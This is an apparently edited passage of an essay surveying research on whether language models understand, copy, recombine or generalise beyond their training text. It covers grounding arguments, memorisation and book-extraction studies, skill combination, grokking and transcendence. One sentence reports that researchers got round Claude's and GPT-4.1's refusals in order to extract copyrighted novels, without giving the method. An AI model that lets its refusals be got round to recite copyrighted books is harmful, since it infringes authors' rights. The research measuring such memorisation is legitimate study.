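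Language models get their information about the world through people, but people also rely on each other for it. Most people who talk about enriched uranium, for example, have only read or heard about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to post-training for the history of selection. When training rewards a model for true answers, internal states survive partly because they carry information about how things are, and a false answer counts as a failure by the standard of the training. In a summary of the final version, published in 2026, they add more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the position of the pieces helps a model predict the next move.

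The argument from post-training depends on what the training rewards. Raters can prefer an answer that contains a falsehood, as in the ketchup example, so training on their preferences may select states that track what raters like. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state can have the function of tracking something without being accurate, since a prey animal often flees from predators that aren't there. But this doesn't settle whether the state's function is to track ketchup or opinions about ketchup. Training on checkable answers supports their argument better, though those answers come mostly from mathematics and other formal subjects.

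Other critics reject the whole approach. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 summary, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, and asked how language models differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything or have minds, so they could accept that a controller has states about temperature without granting it much else. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) holds that grounding is an achievement of organisms that encounter the world and have concerns in it.

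In their 2020 argument, Bender and Koller exclude systems that learn from reading-comprehension questions with marked answers, because such data go beyond form. They allow that a sufficiently sophisticated network might learn "some aspects of meaning" from them. Current chat assistants train on large collections of questions with good answers, so the original argument applies, at most, to these assistants before post-training.

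### What the mathematics shows

The premise that no one can recover a relation from one side of it sounds like a theorem. William Merrill has studied how much of it is true with two groups of colleagues, and one of their results favours Bender and Koller while the other goes against them.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues start from unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They give the learner an oracle that answers whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than real code could provide. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions in a way that lets another program use the representations to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

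Meaning can be learned from text alone when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value, so "2+2" and "4" get the same number. When values vary with context, learning meaning this way is impossible in general. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of programming languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages can test whether a number n is smaller than M. If the learner tries many values of n up to 1,000 and the result is always yes, M could still be either 1,001 or infinite. Trying larger values doesn't settle whether M is infinite as long as the result is still yes.

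The proof assumes that the learner can ask only finitely many questions, must be right in every context, and starts without knowing which language in the family it is learning. It also assumes that the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding code. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar limit there. However, a programmer who could run these programs would have the same problem after any finite number of runs, so the example shows a limit of finite evidence more than a weakness specific to text. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to learn everything relevant about M.

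The later result concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) first consider speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe, and prove that x entails y exactly when such a speaker, having said x, is as likely to say y next as to repeat x.

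A small case shows why. Suppose that John has no cats, one cat or two cats, each with probability 1/3. A speaker who knows the number can say "at least one", say "at least two" or stop, and chooses with equal probability among whichever of these are open without saying anything false. If John has two cats, all three are open, so any particular pair of sentences has a probability of 1/9. If he has one cat, only "at least one" and stopping are open. Averaging over the three situations gives:

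| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| at least two | at least two | 4/108 |
| at least two | at least one | 4/108 |
| at least one | at least one | 13/108 |
| at least one | at least two | 4/108 |

The probabilities in the first two rows are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one". "At least one" does not entail "at least two", because the last two rows differ. Someone could work this out from the probabilities alone, without knowing that the sentences are about cats.

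Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore extend the proof to speakers who weigh how informative a sentence is against the effort of saying it. For them, x entails y exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The proof assumes that listeners take in everything they hear, so that saying something twice tells them nothing new. People in fact repeat themselves in case a listener has missed something. It also assumes an ideal model, which has learned the exact probability of every text. To estimate the probabilities by counting, one would need around 10<sup>10</sup> sentences for sentences of four words, roughly the training data of GPT-3, and 10<sup>17</sup> for sentences of ten words.

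A neural network might do better than counting, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of 2022 did. The formula depends on how likely a speaker is to say the same sentence twice in a row, and speakers do this so rarely that training does little to improve a model's estimate of it. Merrill and colleagues did recover entailment better than chance in a toy language with seven utterances and three possible situations, using a simple model based on word counts.

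The two results are compatible, since one is about finitely many questions and the other about perfect knowledge of probabilities. Together they show that the premise is false as a general principle. A list of married men does carry information about their wives if someone has sorted it by the wives' ages, and people similarly choose their sentences according to what they believe. The results don't show how much a real model recovers this way, but researchers can study that by looking inside the model. Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so a learner could know that "at least two cats" entails "at least one cat" and have no idea what a cat is. The proof therefore supports Piantadosi and Hill's kind of meaning more than Bender and Koller's.

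### Pictures, intent and accountability

Bender and Koller never denied that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data. In one of their tests, a model gets English text and photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Models that learn from captioned images do have that connection. In 2026 Bender conceded that image-and-text models may meet the definition, though in an "extremely thin" way. Going by the definition, one might call it thin because a caption links the word "dog" to a picture of a dog but gives little indication of why anyone would mention the dog.

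Coelho Mollo and Millière regard pictures as neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In the 2023 version of their paper, they imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people ever saw, heard and did. It would have far richer data than a language model, but it too would only predict the next piece of a recording that other people had made. They are more interested in recent robot models whose training depends on whether their actions succeed, because the results of those actions in the world help to select the models' internal states.

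Bender's case now rests more on what people do with language. Bender (2026), in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, describes communication as a joint activity and says that "the meaning is not in the text". In one example, someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes, but denies having recommended an umbrella. The standing meaning of "yes" doesn't settle whether the answer was a recommendation. The two have to work out what the speaker is committed to, and the person who asked can then hold the speaker to it.

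A critic can accept that a model's words refer to things, and even that its internal states are about the world, but still deny that the model means anything by what it writes. On this view, the model has no purposes of its own and cannot take responsibility for its statements. Neither objection limits how much a model could learn from text. Researchers disagree about whether meaning can be learned from text alone. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, reported in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

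### Meaning and new truths

The claim that meaning cannot be learned from text alone does not imply that a language model cannot come up with anything new, though it is often taken to. Bender and Koller themselves separate performance from understanding when they discuss models that learn to translate from separate texts in each language, without paired translations. They write that if these models came to translate as well as other systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Discovery, too, might not require understanding.

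Suppose that A often tells B when ants swarm on her island, and B often tells A when it rains on his. The octopus has never seen an ant or felt rain, but it notices that "ants" in A's messages tends to come two days before "rain" in B's. It has also read sentences such as "The crabs come out two days after the full moon" and learned when the islanders use that sentence pattern. After taking B's place, it writes to A, "It rains here two days after your ants swarm." The message is true, and neither A nor B had noticed the connection.

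By the 2020 definition, the octopus has understood none of this, since it cannot connect the words with ants or rain and does not intend to tell anyone about the weather. But A reads the message using the words' conventional English meanings, as Bender and Koller say she would, and on that reading it is true. She can check it against her notes. A could be credited with the discovery because only she knows what it is about, but she still learned it from a message that the octopus, by that definition, did not understand.

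## Copying and recombination

The copying claim is the easiest of the five to check, because anyone who has the training text can search it for the model's output.

### Measuring how much text is new

The usual measure of novelty is the share of a text's n-word sequences that do not occur in the training corpus. The result depends heavily on n. In the sentence "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham", from the word-count table, none of the eight word pairs is new. One of the seven three-word sequences, "Sam I do", is new, so the score for n = 3 is 14%. The full nine-word sequence is also new, so the score for n = 9 is 100%. A novelty score therefore means little without the value of n and a comparison with human writing, since people reuse phrases too.

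Early comparisons of model and human text disagreed about how often models produce new sequences. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-2 and some smaller models with a set of measures called RAVEN. Short sequences were less often new in the models' text than in human text, while long ones were new at least as often. The models also copied some passages of more than 1,000 words. In 2024 William Merrill and colleagues used a faster search method, Rusty-DAWG, on a later family of models and found the opposite pattern, in which sequences of more than four tokens were less often new in the models' text than in human text.

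In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much web text chat models reproduce in ordinary use. They gave the leading chat models of 2024 3,696 everyday requests, such as writing a travel post about Rwanda, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches of at least 50 characters. These matches made up between 7% and 15% of each model's text. The median for people writing on similar tasks was zero, though their film reviews averaged over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised.

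Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so some of these matches are stock phrases. But when the models wrote news articles about events from before the end of their training data, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events, which suggests that the models had memorized some of the text. Long matches were rare, with about 2.5% of the outputs containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. The models copied much more when they explained things than when they wrote fiction. Responses to encyclopedia-style requests had an average overlap of over 27%, while half the short stories contained no match.

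Aerni and colleagues had to use the web as a stand-in for the training data, because the companies do not publish it. The developers of the OLMo models publish theirs, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of it in a few seconds. The tool's index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows, so a single look-up finds the longest match for any stretch of output. In a Tolkien-style story by OLMo, the tool highlighted "I'm going on an adventure", which also occurs in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. In a correct solution to a competition problem, it highlighted the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The second match is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who does the calculation correctly in standard notation writes the same line. Liu and colleagues warn that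 a match does not show what caused the output.

Exact matching also misses some copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of a longer piece of code first when the variables had been renamed, because each new name interrupts the match. Measured overlap therefore underestimates copying in this respect, though it overestimates it in another.

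### Whole books

Models can store far more than phrases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They took 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this every ten characters throughout the book. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce all 50 with a probability of only 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%.

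Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from the collection the books came from, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the rest. It had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by one of the authors who sued the model's developer.

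As a check, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training. They found no memorised text except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The only passages it could continue from one such book were a few famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. This suggests that models mainly memorise text that occurs many times in their training data, though Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why models memorise some passages and not others.

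Commercial chat models have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. With Claude and GPT-4.1 they first had to get round refusals. Most of their attempts on books still in copyright yielded 10% or less, even though they had mostly chosen books they knew Llama had memorised.

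These experiments show what a model can recite when someone asks it to continue a book word for word, but they don't show that its other output is recited too. Models do copy some famous texts and a good deal of standard explanatory prose, but the claim that they copy their output in general is false.

### What the pieces are

A critic can give up the claim that models copy text and still say that they only rearrange what they have read. The strength of this claim depends on the size and kind of the pieces being rearranged, which Bender's word "remix" doesn't specify.

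If the pieces are strings of several words, the claim is strong and can be tested with the overlap figures. A program that spliced together strings of ten words or more would produce text in which nearly every word belonged to a match. In the experiment by Aerni and colleagues, at least 85% of the average model's text lay outside any match of 50 characters. Their web collection was incomplete, so the true figure is lower, but it would have to be far lower to be consistent with splicing.

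Language models could also be recombining sentence patterns. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same pattern, though they share only one word. Of the recurring patterns in the models' text, 76% also occurred in the pretraining data, compared with 35% for human text. Since Shaib and colleagues searched only the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a sample of the data, the comparison shows that models write more conventional sentences than people do. This supports the critics on style, but a conventional sentence can still express a new idea, such as a new theorem.

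Combining facts is harder than rearranging strings of text. Suppose one passenger writes that line 3 ends at Mill, and another writes that line 7 starts at the old flour works, which is the same stop. A program that joins notes only where they use the same name will miss the connection. A model that finds it has still only combined two facts from its training text, but it had to infer that both names refer to one place. Historians and detectives often make inferences of this kind.

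If the pieces being recombined are steps of inference, the claim that models only recombine text excludes almost nothing. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, one writes them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them, and rewrites the result as 2(a + b + 1). Every step is in school textbooks. In formal logic, a proof is by definition a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. Human proofs that took centuries to find are therefore also recombinations of old steps. The hard part is choosing a useful sequence from an enormous number of possibilities, and the word "recombination" doesn't describe how anyone does that. A critic could make a different and substantial claim, that models can't invent the new definitions that difficult proofs often need.

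### Counting combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) take the "stochastic parrots" claim to mean that everything a model has learned to do was already in its training text. They object that there are far more possible combinations of skills than any corpus could contain, so a model that can handle even 10% of them must handle some that weren't in its training text.

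Suppose that there are 1,000 skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question). The number of ways to choose five of them is

$$\binom{1000}{5}=\frac{1000\cdot 999\cdot 998\cdot 997\cdot 996}{5\cdot 4\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 1}\approx 8\times 10^{12}$$

With 1,000 possible topics, the number of combinations of five skills and a topic rises to about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would make 300 billion passages of 50 tokens, but a passage can illustrate more than one combination. If each passage used ten skills, it would contain 252 different sets of five, so the corpus could in principle contain about 76 trillion examples. That is more than enough for all the combinations without topics. If each passage is about one topic, though, those examples would cover less than 1% of the combinations with topics.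 The argument therefore works only if it includes topics or uses larger sets of skills.

Arora and Goyal also give a theory of how models acquire such combinations. They assume that every text requires a random selection of skills and that a model's avoidable prediction error shows up as wrong answers to questions about the text. They also rely on the observation that making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves this error. From these premises they prove that the larger model should be at least as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Random selection is the weakest assumption, since real texts use some skills together much more often than others.

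Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested whether models can combine skills in a short text. They drew k skills at random from a list of 101, added one of 100 topics, and asked for a text that used all of them. The text could have at most k − 1 sentences, so a model could not write one sentence per skill. When they asked for four skills on the topic of duelling, GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and says victory is as certain as an object falling (everyday physics). The duellist claims to be nimble, as most duellists of such renown are (statistical syllogism), and says that only uneven ground could cause a defeat (self-serving bias). The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check it.

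The table shows the share of combinations for which GPT-4 got full marks in at least one of three attempts. The stricter version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name.

| Skills to combine | Original version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% |

Most of the other models failed almost completely at three or four skills.

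With only 101 skills and 100 topics, there are about 8 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, fewer than the number of sentences in a large corpus. Yu and colleagues therefore needed an estimate of how rare the combinations are. In a public corpus of at most 50 billion sentences, they put the average frequency of the less common skills at no more than 1.44% and that of a topic at no more than 0.22%. If skills occur independently of each other, a given combination of five appears on average at most

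$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times 5\times 10^{10} \approx 0.07$$

times. At most 7% of the combinations can then be in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its successes were new. For six skills, the corpus could contain at most 0.1% of the combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%.

The result for five skills depends on the size of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. If GPT-4 was trained on ten times as much text as the public corpus contains, the 7% would become 70% and the argument would fail. For six skills the argument would still hold, at 1% against 8%. But Yu and colleagues tested at most 100 combinations of each size, so the 8% represents only a handful of successes. They also checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills. GPT-4 graded its own answers, though the researchers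 checked samples. Five human graders differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

A critic can accept all this and still say, correctly, that GPT-4 was recombining, since it already had every skill on the list. But it was combining skills, and a sentence that has to serve as both a metaphor and a step in an argument is not two older sentences joined together. Human writers also do much of their work by combining skills in this way.

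### Rules for invented languages

Skill-Mix tests models on unusual combinations of familiar things. To test the strong claim that surface patterns explain everything a model does, Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and designed the rules so that ordinary word statistics would often lead the model away from the right answer.

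The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 base model, and Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode, which they counted as two models. Each model produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules. To check whether the rules could have appeared in the training data, the researchers searched eight large public corpora for 19 typical strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts. They could not search the private training data of GPT-4o or Qwen.

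The first group of rules used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, the second and third prompts should have similar effects. The table shows the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output.

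| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen, no reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The researchers removed comments and other text around the stories before counting for the first three models. The last two rows are for raw output. Just listing the pairs had some effect on every model, but the instruction to use them had a much larger effect on all except Llama.

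The second group of rules required the models to put an irrelevant extra verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". In English, verbs that occur close together tend to be related in meaning. One version of the prompt emphasized that the extra verb should be unrelated to the main verb. With that version, all five models chose less similar verbs, as measured by the distance between word vectors. They also marked fewer verbs correctly, apparently because of the extra demand.

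The hardest rules involved translating between two invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future tense in the second, and the model had to follow about 15 such rules at once. All five models' answers came closer to the correct one than random strings did. A second task replaced letters with digits and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning sometimes produced the exact translation.

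Zimmerman and colleagues say they have shown that rule-following exists, not that it is reliable, and they don't claim to have found reasoning or human-like understanding. Because they looked only at outputs, they can't tell whether a model that failed had missed the rule or recognized it but couldn't apply it. They also report that a copying error made two of the three wordings of one story prompt identical. A second part of the study, with more rules, is still to come.

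### Whether this refutes "surface statistics"

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that surface statistics explain everything a model does. The exact translations are the best candidate, because a correct answer of that length is very unlikely to come from chance or from echoing the prompt.

In the test by Zimmerman and colleagues, the model had to work out a procedure from an English description, with no program written for it and no help from the usual statistics of the symbols. This counts against the surface-statistics account, whether or not one calls it meaning. Critics can object to the paper's phrase for the result, "meaning-mediated abstraction", because a short program could carry out the translation rules without understanding tense.

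A critic could also reply that models have seen many instructions of the form "replace A with B", in codes and puzzles as well as in post-training. They surely have, but a pattern that works for any A and B, including symbols the model has never seen in those roles, is not a surface pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues agree that everything in their results is pattern matching at some level of abstraction, but if a critic stretches "statistics" to cover all of it, the word no longer rules out anything a model might do.

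The critics' position is much stronger for models without post-training, which are closest to the systems Bender and colleagues described in 2021. Llama was the only such model in the study and gave the weakest evidence against it. In the story test, telling Llama to use the new language had no reliable effect beyond that of listing the letter pairs. Llama did better than random strings at the translation with letters, but a model that only repeated parts of the prompt might do so too, and Llama's advantage disappeared when the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Its choice of less similar verbs is better evidence, but a prompt that asks for randomness could make a model's output more erratic even if the model isn't following the rule. Given these results, a critic has to give up the strong claim for Qwen with reasoning but could still defend it for a base model like Llama.

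## Generalisation beyond the training examples

Zimmerman and colleagues studied only what models wrote, so they could not explain how a model comes to follow a rule it has never seen in use. Researchers have worked this out almost completely for a much smaller network that does one kind of sum.

### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The training data gave the answers for 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

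The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as a table of memorised answers would. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network was adding:

1. It places each number on a circle. In the simplest version each unit is 1/113 of a full turn, so 100 lies at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. The network represents these angles by their sines and cosines.
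2. It adds the angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The sum here is 477.9°, which is the same direction as 117.9°, so the circle takes care of the remainder.
3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle of c and takes the cosine. This is highest when c brings it back exactly to zero, which 37 does.

The network they studied most closely used five circles at once, on which each unit is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large a turn. If all five count equally, the score of an answer c is

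$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

One circle alone would barely distinguish the right answer from some wrong answers. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Its total over all five circles is only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies from its output, and improved slightly when they removed everything else.

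The same technique shows when the network switched from memorising to calculating. During the first 1,400 passes, its performance on the training sums did not depend on the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it depended on them increasingly, although the network still failed on unseen sums. The network had therefore learned most of the algorithm before its performance on unseen sums jumped, which happened when it lost its memorised answers.

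The training did not reward the network for getting unseen sums right. But it included weight decay, a constant slight pressure to make the weights smaller, and the trigonometric algorithm needs smaller weights than a table of memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never switched from memorised answers to the algorithm. Both solutions fitted the examples, so which one the network learned depended on an inductive bias, a learner's tendency to learn some kinds of pattern rather than others.

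The experiment refutes the general claim that a system trained only to predict answers can do no more than store and rearrange its examples. But a network trained on about 3,800 sums, repeated thousands of times, is very different from a language model, and it learned to add, which people already knew how to do.

### Which documents an answer depends on

Nobody has analysed a large language model this thoroughly, but researchers can study which training documents its answers depend on. Retraining the model without a given document would show that document's effect directly. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the effect mathematically, from how the document and the answer each relate to the model's weights. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked 5 million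 pretraining documents by their influence on the answers.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The table shows how often the researchers found the answer among the 500 most influential documents.

| Model | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
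| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found the result of at least one step in lower-ranked documents, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues also tried questions that looked similar but needed no calculation, and these mostly lacked the shared pattern of influence.

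So the models seem to have learned a method from some documents and applied it to new numbers. The study's main weakness is that its 5 million documents are only a small part of the pretraining data, so the most influential documents for the mathematical questions may be missing. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the models would then have to look up sums with small numbers in very rare documents. They don't deny that models sometimes retrieve answers, or that their reasoning can be brittle.

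The documents contained the method, but applying it to new cases takes more than reciting them, just as a pupil who has learned from a textbook how to find the slope of any line can find slopes that the book doesn't give.

### A city that no document names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn something that none of its training documents stated. They further trained GPT-3.5 on short texts about places with names such as "City 50337". Each text gave only the distance or direction from one of these places to a known city, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. In principle, three distances are enough to identify a place. The first puts it somewhere on a circle, the second usually narrows this to two points, and the third rules out one of them.

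City 50337 was Paris, one of five hidden cities covered by 25,225 training examples. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of a hidden one, because these would have made the task too easy, and added noise to the distances so that the model could not recognise exact figures. They then asked the model to name the city without showing it the distances again or letting it reason in writing. Over ten training runs, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. When it had to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

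The model had apparently worked out the city during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the distances into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it did little better than guessing.

Another version tested whether a model could combine many pieces of weak evidence. Treutlein and colleagues trained each model on single tosses of a biased coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Using the probabilities each trained model gave, the researchers correctly identified its coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

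These abilities were unreliable. Models could write down simple functions such as x + 14 after seeing only inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more complex ones. GPT-3.5 had also learned where Paris was before the experiment, so it only had to attach a new label to it. Still, no training text stated that City 50337 was Paris, and no single text contained enough information to work it out. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that later research found models can also infer and describe the behaviour they are being trained to display.

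### Doing better than every source

One might expect a model that imitates people to be at most as good as the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use their title word for cases where it is better. If R is the average quality of the answers on some test, a model *f* transcends its sources *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>k</sub> when

$$R(f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can't score higher than its best source by reproducing its sources' answers in the proportions in which they occur, if all the sources contribute equally on every question. Its score is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best one. The result changes if the model always gives its most probable answer. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens according to the model's probabilities,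 and near zero it almost always takes the most probable one.

Suppose that 100 people write about the same facts, and each gets about 20% of them right. On a given question, about 20 people give the right answer. If the other 80 scatter their errors over 50 plausible wrong answers, a model trained on all this text gives the right answer a probability of about 20% and each wrong one about 1.6% on average. A model that samples from these probabilities is right about 20% of the time, like the people, but one that always picks the most probable answer is almost always right.

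In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated experts about invented people and places. Each expert was right about 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The trained model got over 80% of the facts right when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

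The method fails if people make the same mistakes. If 30 of the 80 share a misconception, the model will repeat it. The method also fails if there are only four plausible wrong answers, since each then gets as many votes as the right one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small transformers on the written moves of online games, without giving them the rules or the board position. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, and at a temperature near zero it played at a rating of about 1,450 to 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did no better than the best players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players differ less in their choice of moves, which leaves fewer scattered errors to cancel out. The gain came mostly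 from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder.

Zhang and colleagues warn that none of this is evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts. In the example with 100 people, 20 had already written down the right answer. But a reader who doesn't know which 20 to believe can still learn something from the model.

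Abreu and colleagues call this first mode of transcendence "denoising" and describe two others. "Selection" works even when people share misconceptions, as long as they write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each would score 60% on a test covering both equally. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that matches the text is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time in both fields. If they write equally about both subjects, it is right only 60% of the time. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models reached almost perfect accuracy with enough experts who mostly kept to their own fields, even when each expert knew only 10% or 1% of the facts.

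The third mode, "generalisation", matters most for the recombination and no-new-knowledge claims, because no expert knows the answer. One expert might know which town a woman was born in, and another might know who the mayor of that town is, but neither can name the mayor of her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that one expert knew in full. On two-step questions that needed two experts, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple strategy of guessing common answers. More varied wording in the training texts raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

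The model therefore combined facts from different people, but did so poorly in one step. Abreu and colleagues note that writing down the intermediate step turns the problem into selection, because each of the two facts has an expert who knows it. They also say that their three modes don't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Facts learned in one direction

The "reversal curse" is a much more severe problem than the difficulty with two-step questions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 different wordings. For some facts the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after.

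| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a model had been trained on sentences that put a person's name before their description, and was then asked who fit the description, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, though, so they did not lack the necessary logic.

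Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". A learner that reversed every statement would wrongly conclude from "a whale is a mammal" that a mammal is a whale. But this doesn't justify GPT-3's failure in the experiment, because each description was meant to fit only one person.

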